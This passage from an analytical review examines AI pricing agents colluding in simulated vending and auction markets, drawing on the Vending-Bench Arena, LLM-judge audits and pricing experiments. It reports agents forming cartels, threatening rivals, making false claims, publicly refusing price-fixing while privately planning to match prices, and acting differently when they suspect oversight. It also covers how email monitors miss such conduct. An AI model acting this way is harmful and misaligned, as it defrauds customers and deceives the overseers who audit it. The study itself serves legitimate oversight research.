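The 2.6% figure could understate collusion for three reasons. First, a false claim moves an email into the false-claim category "whatever its Stage A label", according to the paper. Taken literally, that rule would remove a cartel proposal from the collusion count if the sender also lied about its own current price. Second, the judge may miss short acceptances, because an email containing only "agreed" has no price or territory, and the codebook has a neutral category for brief acknowledgements. Third, threats to punish a rival that leaves a pact are counted as threats, not collusion. Emails wrongly labelled as collusive would have the opposite effect,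 and with so few collusive emails, even a handful of these errors would matter.

To check the judge, Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. The overall misconduct rate was 11.5% with Gemini and 10.4% with GPT, close to the original 12.6%. The judges agreed less about which emails to flag. All three flagged the same 192 emails, while 428 were flagged by at least one. On the 50 hand-labelled emails, the three judges made the same decisions about misconduct and so missed the same misaligned emails, which shows that agreement among judges does not rule out shared errors.

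One of the paper's four authors works at Andon Labs, which owns the simulation. The company doesn't distribute it publicly, but other researchers can apply for access. Until someone outside the project relabels the emails, the rate depends on one team's codebook and a very small human check.

The evidence of intent is stronger for collusion than for false claims. An agent is less likely to propose a price floor by accident than to misremember a payment. The judge had a reasoning summary for 218 of the misaligned emails and found explicit confirmation of bad intent in 33. Most of those 33 concerned collusion, and none was a false claim. Before writing to a rival about prices, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent noted that it should "consider reaching out to George about pricing coordination".

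### Which agents propose pacts, and when

The share of emails that were misaligned varied widely between models, from 3.5% to 38.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate even though it was also the judge, so it evidently wasn't lenient towards its own emails. Explicit proposals to collude made up an unusually large share of the misaligned emails from Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1. Even at the average share of 21%, collusive emails would have been 8% of everything Sonnet 4.6 wrote to rivals, three times the rate for the whole corpus. Its actual figure was probably higher.

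The provider and the model's general ability explain little of this variation. Misconduct rates varied more than four times as much among models from the same provider as among provider averages. A model's profit when running a vending business alone had almost no relation to its misconduct rate (a rank correlation of −0.07). However, the ranking of individual models is unreliable because there were only 21 to 469 emails per model.

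An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email to a rival that had recently sent it one. If at least one of the rival's last five emails to the agent was misaligned, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. When Li and colleagues compared each agent only with itself, the odds were still 1.42 times as high. These figures cover every kind of misconduct, so they don't show how often agents accept cartel proposals. They fit the idea that collusion spreads through replies, but an agent could also refuse a proposal or change the subject, and neither would count as misconduct.

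Agents with little stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email, but the increase seems to come from manipulation, such as inventing urgency. For collusion and threats combined, the estimated odds ratio was 0.86, with a range from 0.31 to 2.35, so there's no sign that scarcity led agents to collude.

The odds of misconduct fell by about 10% every 30 days during the year, which compounds to a drop of roughly three quarters over 12 such periods. Li and colleagues had expected an increase, since people playing repeated games tend to defect as a known end approaches. Part of the decline could have come from badly behaved agents going bankrupt, but individual agents also misbehaved less over time.

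A decline in price pacts would make sense, because a price floor agreed in the first month can raise profits for the rest of the year, while one agreed in the last fortnight has little time to do so and no later rounds in which to punish cheating. In a worked example from the codebook, an agent proposes charging $3.49 for Coke and estimates that this will earn each seller about $85 over the remaining 18 days. By the usual reasoning about last rounds, such a pact should collapse at once. But the measured trend covers mostly false claims, so it can't confirm that agents lost interest in cartels for this reason.

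Li and colleagues measured whether agents kept promises, but only promises to send money or goods, which they could check against the simulator's records. Agents kept 56.9% of the 58 promises in misaligned emails and 31.5% of the 467 in neutral ones. All four models with enough promises of both kinds followed this pattern. This is evidence that misaligned emails are not empty talk, but it doesn't show that agents keep price agreements. Sending a promised payment is a single act, while keeping to a price floor means turning down a daily chance to undercut the others. The result matters for cartels mainly because agents in the Arena can pay each other, and side payments greatly increased collusion in Agranov and Yariv's auctions with students.

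### Newer models in the same simulation

Andon Labs' separate results for later models suggest that the corpus average is a poor guide to any particular group of agents. Its post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had all formed price cartels, and that Opus 4.8 still did so, though less often. In one run, an Opus 4.8 agent accepted a pact, raised the price of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". That assessment is the agent's own, and the post doesn't report how long the higher prices lasted.

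Opus 4.8 also tried to enforce its pacts. When a rival called Eastport lowered its prices, the agent wrote that it and another seller had "far deeper reserves" for a price war, and asked Eastport to restore the agreed prices. The theory of repeated games requires this kind of threat, and the agent paired it with an offer to forgive, as Fonseca and Normann's students did in their chats.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs from June with Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 initiated every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations but made none, and GPT-5.5 never accepted. Because the three models behaved so differently, a single collusion rate for "language models" would mean little here. One seller's refusal is also a serious problem for the others, since Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option. Fable 5 finished last of the three,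 although the post doesn't establish that its failed or partial cartels were the reason.

Five runs are few, so the company ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed a price-fixing cartel in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would arise about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not established. The evidence that cartels weren't rare for either model is much stronger, since even for Opus 4.8 the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 10% of runs.

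In its reasoning, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it under the name of market stabilisation. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests*, it answered one invitation with "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices" while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. A classifier that reads emails would record that reply as a refusal that protects competition, although a researcher watching the prices might record the start of tacit collusion.

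Several of the agents knew or suspected that they were in a simulation. Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned that the simulation allowed price coordination by message, and at other times declined to coordinate because it might be penalized. The runs can't show how such agents would behave with real customers. They might behave better if they hold back when people could be hurt, or worse if they refrained in the simulation only because they expected its operators to be watching.

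### The $2.15 floor and 14 broken truces

In the July 2026 runs with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the $2.15 pact that Reece describes failed at once when the Sol agent cut its price to $2.14.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, and attributes the numbers to Andon Labs. Vending Times (2026), a trade publication, gives the same numbers but calls the truces agreements. Both are second-hand accounts of the company's results, so they don't confirm each other independently. They also leave out how many truces each agent made, so we can't tell whether Opus 5 broke most of its truces or only a small share. An agent that joins more pacts has more to break, and Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games.

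TechRepublic also reports that Opus 5 at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, yet later proposed price floors and a division of products between sellers. Dividing products might have lasted longer than a price floor, because it is easier to notice a seller stocking a product assigned to a rival than one cutting a price by a cent. None of the accounts compares the two.

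Breaking truces didn't clearly lead to higher earnings. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports final balances in the Arena of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Opus 5, which had the most breaches, therefore came second, and Kimi K3, which had the fewest, came third. Vending Times reports that Opus 5 finished first with $11,182, but TechFeed gives almost exactly that figure as Opus 5's average in the version of the test without competitors.

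The cut to $2.14 was only one cent, which helps explain why such pacts are fragile. Each bottle cost $1.50, so the margin was 65 cents at the floor and 64 cents after the cut. Suppose 90 customers a day each buy one bottle from the cheapest seller, splitting equally between sellers who tie. Under the pact, each of the three sellers earns 30 × $0.65, or $19.50 a day. A seller that cuts to $2.14 alone earns 90 × $0.64, or $57.60. If the others match $2.14 the next day, each seller earns $19.20.

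| Day | Cheater's profit | Profit if it had kept to $2.15 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day of the cut | $57.60 | $19.50 | +$38.10 |
| Each later day at $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.50 | −$0.30 |

At the matched price, the cheater would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one day of undercutting, so matching a small cut barely punishes it. To deter cheating, the rivals would have to charge much less for a while, and each would lose profit by doing so. The customer numbers are invented, and the gain would be smaller if the cheater's machine had too little stock to serve everyone who wanted the cheaper drink. But the Opus agent reportedly responded by matching, and a calculating rival that expected no more than that would cut its price again.

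The example also shows that prices can stay above competitive levels after a pact breaks. At $2.14, customers pay a cent less than the sellers agreed. If prices had stopped there, the agreement would have been counted as a failure even though buyers were still paying nearly the full cartel price. If the sellers had kept undercutting by a cent a day, prices would have taken about two months to reach cost. Judging the harm requires the whole series of prices, which none of the accounts provides.

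### Why the rates differ so much

Set side by side, the results range from almost never to almost always.

| Evidence | Models | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | 13 models | Collusive emails | About 68 of 2,583 (2.6%) |
| Li and colleagues, August 2026 | 13 models | Runs with a collusive email | At most 17 of 20 |
| Andon Labs, June 2026, other simulations | Claude Fable 5 | Runs with a cartel | 9 of 12 |
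| Andon Labs, June 2026, other simulations | Claude Opus 4.8 | Runs with a cartel | 4 of 12 |
| Inc. Russia, on the July 2026 runs | Claude Opus 5, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 | Runs in which Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel | 6 of 6 |
| Andon Labs, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Runs with collusion | 0 of 4 |

Differences between models and small samples explain some of the range. The September group had no collusion in four games, but its true rate could still be as high as 53%. The first two rows differ because they summarize the same emails in different ways, one as the share of emails that are collusive and the other as the share of runs with at least one collusive email. Li and colleagues' runs contain 129 emails on average, so if each email had an independent 2.6% chance of being collusive, about 97% of runs would contain at least one. The actual share is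 at most 85%, probably because collusive emails come in clusters and some runs have few emails.

A pact also takes few messages. To get all four sellers to agree, an agent has to email three rivals separately and get three replies, so six emails are enough to fix prices for a year. The corpus averages only about 3.4 collusive emails per run, so many runs probably contain only an unanswered proposal or a deal between two sellers, which the other two could undercut. Some agents did try to assemble a full cartel one rival at a time. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent that wrote to George claimed it was already in discussion with two other sellers, and offered him supplier contacts if he needed them.

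A successful pact may produce fewer messages than a failing one, because agents don't need to mention a price floor while everyone keeps to it, whereas a breach brings complaints, threats and new proposals. A monitor that ranks markets by their share of collusive emails could put a quarrelling cartel above a stable one that costs customers more. Where agents have little else to discuss, the share of collusive messages will be high whatever the outcome. *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that every model it tested used the chat channel to form cartels in eight-round auctions.

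The comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 shows that cartels do not increase in proportion to messages. Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and that more than twice as large a share of them concerned coordination. It must therefore have sent at least 12 times as many coordination emails, yet it formed cartels in only 2.25 times as many runs (9 of 12, compared with 4 of 12). Part of the reason is that a run counts once, however many cartels form in it. If cartels formed at random and independently, this increase in runs would take about 3.4 times as many cartels. That is still far below 12, so most of Fable 5's additional coordination emails must have been follow-ups, repeated attempts or failed proposals.

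The length of the pacts is the least certain part of these results. Fourteen truces failed in July, over what appear to be six simulated years, or 2,190 days. Assuming no two overlapped, these truces would have been in force on about 4% of days if each lasted a week, or 19% if each lasted a month. Truces that nobody broke would raise both figures. The agents colluded in every game but rarely wrote about it. Customers may still have paid competitive prices most of the time, but Andon Labs' results, as reported, don't include the durations and prices needed to confirm this.

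## How the number of sellers, their patience and their models change the outcome

In Andon Labs' simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 started cartels, Claude Opus 4.8 joined them and GPT-5.5 refused to, so a market's outcome may depend on which agents are in it. Such simulations vary too many things at once to show which differences between agents matter. Two sets of pricing experiments without a chat channel vary these differences more carefully, but their results appear to conflict. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues) concludes that collusion is fragile because real sellers differ from one another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee) finds that sellers running different models can keep prices as high as identical sellers do, although they share the profit unequally.

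### Patience set by a number in the prompt

Keppo and colleagues used the demand formula from Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model whose weights are public, so other researchers can repeat the work on the same model. In each round, the prompt gave a seller its unit cost, a discount factor, the strategy it had last written and up to 100 rounds of history, but not the demand formula. The seller replied with a price, a reason and a new strategy.

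Only the discount factor represents patience, and it is 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a short-sighted one. A run ends after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if all prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, which the researchers call convergence. Each condition has ten runs.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise above the competitive price | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
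| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model (14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | never |
| One patient, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% | never |

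In the last two rows, the price is the lower of the two sellers' prices in round 1,000.

The first two rows are a better test of short-sightedness than the one Fish and colleagues ran. Their GPT-4 agents barely changed their prices when told to prefer early profit, but here a discount factor of zero removed the whole markup. The agents may still be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than weighing future profits. One patient agent wrote that its discount factor "stresses future gains without engaging in a ruinous price war".

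Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one more than halved the price rise, to 10%, almost exactly midway between the results for two short-sighted sellers and two patient ones. Keppo and colleagues take this as evidence that differences in patience undermine collusion. It shows that impatience lowers prices, as the short-sighted pairs already did, but not that a difference in patience lowers them further.

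Prices should have fallen further under the theory of enforcement, because no threat can deter a seller that ignores the future. Price leadership can explain why they stayed up. A short-sighted seller's best price rises a little when its rival charges more, so a patient seller can raise it by pricing high and accepting fewer customers. The patient seller does best at about $1.64 under the demand formula, and the short-sighted seller's best reply is then $1.55. They charged $1.65 and $1.60 in the run that the paper describes in detail. Neither had to threaten the other, and the short-sighted seller earns about 13% more than its patient rival at those prices.

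The pairs with unequal data may not have been colluding much either. In the run described, the seller that couldn't see its rival's prices chose $1.60 in round 2 and stayed there. The better-informed seller tried $1.65, got no response, and began testing $1.55 in round 41. Its most profitable single-round reply to $1.60 was $1.53, which earns only 0.2% more than $1.55, so it was competing normally against a rival that charged slightly too much. The experiment also had no pairs in which neither seller could see the other's prices, so it can't separate the effect of unequal information from the effect of less information.

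### Why a Q-learning program ended coordination and a smaller model didn't

The Q-learning program had stopped learning, so it set each price from a fixed table based on the two sellers' prices in the previous round. A language-model agent facing it held its price at $1.59, saying it wanted to "foster cooperation". The program kept jumping between prices, and when it charged $1.51, the agent lowered its price too. Keppo and colleagues argue that the program cannot interpret a steady high price as an invitation to cooperate. A smaller language model can interpret it that way. By round 21, the 14-billion-parameter agent had noticed that its rival charged $1.85 and decided to match it.

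This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler one, that the programs failed to coordinate because they hadn't trained together. The researchers trained each program against another Q-learning program and then gave it a new rival. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) notes that such programs fit their policies to the partner they trained with, and Calvano and colleagues' programs colluded far less with new partners even though every seller used Q-learning. The experiment didn't test two Q-learning programs that had trained separately and then played each other for 1,000 rounds. If they also failed to coordinate, unfamiliarity would be the cause, and different algorithms that had adjusted to each other might still collude. A thousand rounds may be too few for that adjustment, since Q-learning usually takes hundreds of thousands.

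Sellers can also fail to converge while pricing above the competitive level. Prices with the program that kept learning were 8% above that level, slightly higher than in the unequal-data pairs, which all converged. The program's random experiments can break a streak of 100 similar prices even when both sellers usually charge high prices. It experiments with a probability that shrinks as e^(−0.004t), where t is the round. If t restarted when the program met the language model, the program would still make about two random choices between rounds 900 and 1,000, and only about one run in ten would have none.

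The difference in model size slowed coordination without lowering the price much. Keppo and colleagues describe the larger model as the leader because it changed its price less often and mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 rounds. But the smaller model charged more during that period, averaging $1.89 compared with $1.82. Once the smaller model had committed to a range of $1.80 to $1.85, the larger one moved to $1.75. At that price, the larger model earns about 15% more than the smaller one when the smaller one charges $1.80.

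### Three sellers that charged more than two

Keppo and colleagues then increased the number of patient sellers. They report price rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. The figure for three is surprising because collusion should become harder as sellers join. With identical goods, for example, collusion among n sellers requires a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n, which rises with n.

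The result is surprising partly because the paper measures every price rise from $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, because they compete harder. The monopoly price rises, because in this formula each new seller adds a product, and customers with more products to choose from are less likely to leave when all prices rise. The following table recalculates the results with the right benchmarks for each market. All its figures except the price charged and the reported rise are calculated from the demand formula.

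| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Reported rise | Rise above the market's own competitive price | Profit-gain index | Discount factor needed for the monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 | 0.62 |

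The three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, $2.00. Because this is a round number, it is an obvious price for sellers to settle on without communicating. One of them justified it by saying that it "aligns with competitors' pricing strategies". With two sellers, the best joint price is $1.92, which is a less obvious choice. Researchers could test whether the round number matters by raising every seller's cost and product quality by seven cents, which would raise the monopoly price for three sellers to $2.07. If the agents still chose $2.00, the round number would explain much of the original result.

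The corrected figures also change the results for larger groups, showing that collusion weakened as sellers joined but didn't disappear. Four sellers kept more than half of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, though they took 542 rounds to converge. Five sellers never converged, but in round 1,000 they were charging about 15% more than the competitive price. That figure is cautious because it uses the lowest of their five prices.

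Impatience can't explain the decline, because with a discount factor of 0.95, sellers in all four markets were patient enough to sustain the monopoly price if they could agree on it and punish cheating. The five sellers seem to have had trouble coordinating. Their notes mention price wars, races to the bottom and the need to watch everyone, while the notes from the three-seller market are mostly about staying in line.

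Tolety's *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, from November 2025, found a similar decline in repeated Dutch auctions without communication. The bidders share an interest in holding out for a higher payout from the platform, but whoever accepts first gets the deal. In small auctions they coordinated their timing and got better payouts than they would have by competing. Some converged on a conspicuous moment to accept, while others waited as long as their patience made worthwhile. In larger auctions they went back to competing, consistent with the threshold in Tolety's model. He concludes that changing the structure of the market may prevent collusion more effectively than limiting the models' abilities.

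The number of bidders matters especially in this kind of auction, because one early acceptance ends the round for everyone. If each bidder had an independent 10% chance of accepting early, two bidders would both hold out 81% of the time, and five would all hold out 59% of the time. Collusion can more easily survive a defection in a price-setting market, where four sellers can keep charging a high price while a fifth undercuts them and takes some of their customers.

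### Eleven mixtures of four models

Lee studied four-seller markets with the same demand formula in September 2026. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from one of four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek Flash model), with reasoning set to the lowest available level. The prompt was a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' profit prompt, with a table of the last 20 rounds and two short notes for memory. Four markets used a single model, six had two sellers on each of two models, and one used all four. Lee ran each market 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds of each run.

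The buyers' index measures customers' gains from trade on a scale where 0 is their gain at the monopoly price and 1 is their gain at the competitive price. It is negative if customers are worse off than under a monopoly. In the table, the expected index for a mixed market is the average of its models' indices in markets where all sellers use the same model.

| Market | Profit-gain index | Expected index | Average price | Buyers' index |
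|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | – | $1.91 | 0.21 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | – | $2.29 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | – | $1.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | – | $2.62 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | $2.08 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | $1.82 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | $1.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | $2.06 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | $1.55 | 0.85 |
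| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | $1.55 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | $1.41 | 0.94 |

Individual runs differed widely from the averages. DeepSeek sellers ended near the competitive price in half of their runs and well above it in the other half. In four of the Gemini runs, prices settled far above the monopoly price of $2.05. Lee traces this to the sellers' opening price of $3.00, at which each earns less than half of what it would earn under competition. GPT sellers' prices did not settle in any run. In 14 of 20 runs they drifted above the monopoly level, so customers paid more than a cartel would have charged, and in two they fell below cost. The GPT sellers' low index therefore reflects bad pricing.

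Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the monopoly price, so prices in their markets started high and fell. No model led prices upwards in the usual sense. Gemini sellers made the final price higher because they started highest and stopped cutting early. During rounds 2 to 30, Gemini and Claude sellers responded to about half of rivals' new undercuts by cutting their own prices. After round 30, they did so only about a fifth of the time, and many never changed their price again.

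Prices in these markets stayed high mostly through inertia. A seller that cut its price from the monopoly level to $1.50 while its three rivals kept theirs unchanged would raise its profit per potential customer from 0.20 to 0.34. Rivals responded to only one undercut in five and so posed little threat, which means the settled sellers were passing up extra profit that they could probably have kept for some time.

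In markets with both DeepSeek and Gemini sellers, DeepSeek charged $1.79 on average and Gemini charged $1.85. According to the demand formula, that six-cent difference brings a DeepSeek seller 27% more customers than a Gemini seller. The DeepSeek sellers had a profit-gain index of 0.87, far above the 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers. Gemini's index fell to 0.59, but its sellers were still better off than those in the DeepSeek-only markets.

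Across all six pairings, Lee found that DeepSeek earned more than each of the other models, Claude more than Gemini and GPT, and Gemini more than GPT. Lee says this order also holds when all four models compete together, but Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek in that setting, with an index of 0.16 compared with 0.12. Lee connects the pattern to the theory of price leadership, in which the leader keeps the price high and its followers gain the customers. In that case, an authority looking for the seller responsible for high prices would find one that gained relatively little. This doesn't always hold. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the larger model set a steady high price and then undercut its follower.

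### Variety or the particular mixture

Lee concludes that the presence of particular models affects collusion more than variety does. If variety by itself weakened collusion, mixed markets should fall below their expected index. Two markets, both containing Gemini, were above it, and a third was slightly above. Claude's mixtures with DeepSeek and GPT were below. Over all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that chance could easily produce.

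The individual effects are uncertain, however. None of the seven stays significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Gemini–GPT result changed direction between the first ten runs and the second ten. The drop with all four models is the best supported, since it was almost the same in both halves and passes a second test even after correction. But that market always included a GPT seller, and only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee didn't run a market with only Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, so the variety of models and a single erratic seller are equally good explanations for the drop.

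Customers' results support the case for mixing models more strongly than profits do. A simple average of Lee's results gives a price of $2.08 with one model, $1.77 with two and $1.41 with four. The buyers' index rises from 0.17 to 0.49 and then 0.94. Profits don't reflect this improvement because sellers in some single-model markets charged so much that they reduced their own profits as well as harming customers. Most of the improvement again involves GPT, which charged far too much when it was the only model in the market. Without GPT, the average price was $1.90 with one model and $1.82 with two, a small difference given how much the runs varied.

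The same problem affects the check that Keppo and colleagues ran with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient sellers charged an average of $2.31, a patient and a short-sighted seller charged $2.00, and two sellers with unequal data charged $2.09. Differences between sellers lowered the price, as the researchers expected, but all three prices are above the monopoly price of $1.92. If both sellers charge the average price, the profit-gain index is only 0.14 for the two patient sellers, compared with 0.96 for the pair with unequal patience and 0.83 for the pair with unequal data. The differences made profits much higher because they brought the price closer to the monopoly price.

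### Where the two studies really disagree

The only question both studies tested was whether sellers on different language models can keep prices high. Both found that they can, Keppo and colleagues with larger and smaller models and Lee with Gemini and Claude. Lee also cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of sellers in a Cournot market colluded about as much when their models came from different providers as when they used the same model. In Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, mixed groups weren't always less prone to collude either.

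Sellers can also differ in the software around the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, one agent reads the full price history and sets a price each round. The other works from a summary that hides its rival's prices, and gives a set of probabilities from which the software draws its price. The first agent sets a high price, and the second learns how far to undercut it. The first occasionally returns to the highest permitted price, or briefly cuts its price to win back customers. Both sellers' prices can stay above cost even though their goods are identical. When both agents work from summaries and give probabilities, which they update every 25 rounds, the market moves towards competition, so customers do worse in the mixed market than in this uniform one.

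The disagreement is therefore about differences in patience, data and type of algorithm, which Lee held constant. Much of it comes from what the researchers compared their mixtures with. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with two patient, fully informed sellers, the most collusive pair they had. Lee compares each mixture with the average of its members' single-model markets. By Lee's standard, mixing patient and short-sighted sellers had no effect beyond averaging. If Lee had compared each mixture with the more collusive of its single-model markets, five of the seven would have shown a large fall in collusion, which would have suggested that variety breaks collusion.

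The Q-learning result is the one exception that averaging can't explain. Q-learning programs collude with their training partners and patient language models collude with each other, yet the mixed pairs did badly. This remains the best evidence that variety itself prevents collusion, although the doubt about unfamiliar partners still applies.

Several features of the designs could also matter. Keppo and colleagues used a reasoning model and mostly two sellers, while Lee used four sellers with little or no reasoning. Keppo and colleagues stopped each run once prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds. Lee did not stop runs early because a pilot showed that doing so would have missed late price changes, more for some models than for others. Opening prices probably strongly influenced Lee's results, and a different prompt could change them.

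An experiment to settle the matter would need to combine both designs. It would test four sellers in one market, starting with every single-model group and then mixing two or three models that settle down on their own. Erratic models such as GPT-5 nano would form a separate treatment. Some groups would be all patient, all short-sighted or mixed, and others would have full, limited or unequal data. These groups would provide the baselines that Keppo and colleagues lack. In half of the runs, the researchers would fix everyone's prices for the first ten rounds so that a high opening price could not determine the result.

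Every run would last the same number of rounds, at least 1,000. Near the end, the researchers would apply the punishment check by forcing one seller to undercut the others, since *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) defines collusion by how rivals would react. Lee's sellers mostly ignored undercuts once they had settled, so some of his high-priced markets might fail the check.

The experiment would also need more runs. Results in Lee's markets typically varied by about 0.4 on the profit-gain index from one run to the next, so 20 runs per market are enough to reliably detect a mixing effect of about 0.3, but not one much smaller. Detecting an effect half that size would take about 80 runs per market. This is feasible with small models, since Lee collected all 220 runs in two sessions of under three hours each, but Keppo and colleagues' 100 runs with a reasoning model took more than 2,000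 hours of computing.

If mixing models is enough to protect customers, prices in mixed markets should end up below the average for the same models' single-model markets, even when every seller starts from the same price. If the effect depends on which models are mixed, some combinations should remain above that average and others below it. If the effect of mixing disappears once opening prices are equal, Gemini's influence would come from its tendency to open at $3.00, which the owner of any model could copy or remove with one line in the prompt.

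## What happens when a partner is replaced, an incentive removed or oversight added

Lee and Keppo and colleagues chose their mixtures of sellers before the first round. An owner or a competition authority usually steps in after prices have risen. It can then replace an agent, change its incentives or check the prices it sets. Which of these measures helps depends on what is keeping prices high.

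### Resuming a saved market

In *Sticky Collusion* (October 2026), Joshua Cahyono lets agents play until they collude, saves the full history, and resumes copies of it under different conditions. One copy continues unchanged, another replaces one agent with a fresh agent that has an empty memory, and a third replaces both. This is easy with language-model agents because they carry only text from one round to the next, whereas human participants can't be made to forget part of a game and replay the rest. Because all the copies share the same past, any difference between them must come from the change itself or from randomness in the agents' output, not from how a particular pair came to collude.

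Cahyono tried the design in two markets, using only GPT-6-Luna. The first was Fish and colleagues' two-seller market with their profit prompt. Five pairs played 30 rounds each. Cahyono counted collusion as formed in the second round in which both sellers priced between about $1.70 (halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices) and $2.31 (20% above the monopoly price). Three pairs met this criterion, in rounds 13, 21 and 23, while the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Each of these three markets then continued for ten more rounds in each condition.

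| Sellers in the next ten rounds | Rounds with both prices in the collusive range, over three markets |
|---|---|
| The same two | 30 of 30 |
| One replaced | 9 of 30 |
| Both replaced | 1 of 30 |

Replacing a seller ended the collusion only by pushing prices above the collusive range. New sellers set their first prices near the ceiling stated in their prompt, which was higher than the monopoly price. If an authority ordered a firm to reset its pricing agent, customers could therefore be worse off than under the cartel, at least for a while.

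The pilot can't show how long that would last. The original pairs needed at least 13 rounds to start colluding, so two fresh sellers were unlikely to do so within ten. The 30 rounds in each row come from only three markets, and a single market could account for all but a few of the nine collusive rounds in the second row. The range is also generous at the top, where two sellers earn only about a seventh of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. The pilot didn't include the punishment check.

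The second pilot copied Agrawal and colleagues' double auction, including the sellers' chat and the chief executive's pressure for higher margins. Five sessions ran for 20 rounds, then continued for ten more in four versions. The pressure continued in the first version, stopped without an announcement in the second and stopped with one in the third. In the fourth, Cahyono removed the pressure and wiped the sellers' memory and chat.

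When the versions split, only one session was trading above $92, at $97.13. The other four were between $86.68 and $90.50, around or below the competitive price of $90. In every version of every session, the price then stayed where it was for all ten rounds. Resetting the agents didn't change the price, because even sellers with no memory read the old price in the public record of trades and matched it.

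The lasting prices weren't necessarily collusive, since a price of $87 lasted as well as one of $97. Every lot had a buyer, so nobody gained by undercutting and nothing moved the price back to $90. Cahyono concludes that neither pilot was a usable test. Fresh agents didn't price competitively in either market, so lasting collusion couldn't be distinguished from inertia. The evidence on replacement and lost incentives in markets therefore comes from only three duopolies and one high-priced auction.

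In Cahyono's main experiments, which don't involve markets, two agents check each other's work under a rule they can't satisfy, but are rewarded for approving it anyway. Pairs that had learned to ignore the rule mostly kept ignoring it after the reward stopped, and an agent given a new partner often kept ignoring it alone. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion, so memory can sustain collusion after its original cause has gone. The result may not carry over to rival sellers. An agent in the joint task loses nothing when its partner also approves, while a seller in a cartel gives up the profit from undercutting in every round, whether it is new to the market or was already there.

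### Damages the agents don't know about

An authority could also make high prices less profitable. Garra (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, using the same two-seller market and agents built on DeepSeek-V3.1. Each condition had seven runs with each of Fish and colleagues' two prompts.

One intervention warned the agents in the prompt that the market was monitored. Another imposed hidden damages. In each round, a program calculated a probability of detection by comparing the average price with the competitive and monopoly prices. It multiplied this probability by each seller's accumulated overcharges and subtracted the result from that seller's profit. The agents saw the lower profit but not the reason for it. In the last intervention, a third seller picked a random price around $1.47 in each round, which lowered the competitive price for the other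 two to about $1.38.

The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds. Garra's index is based on prices rather than profits, with 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.
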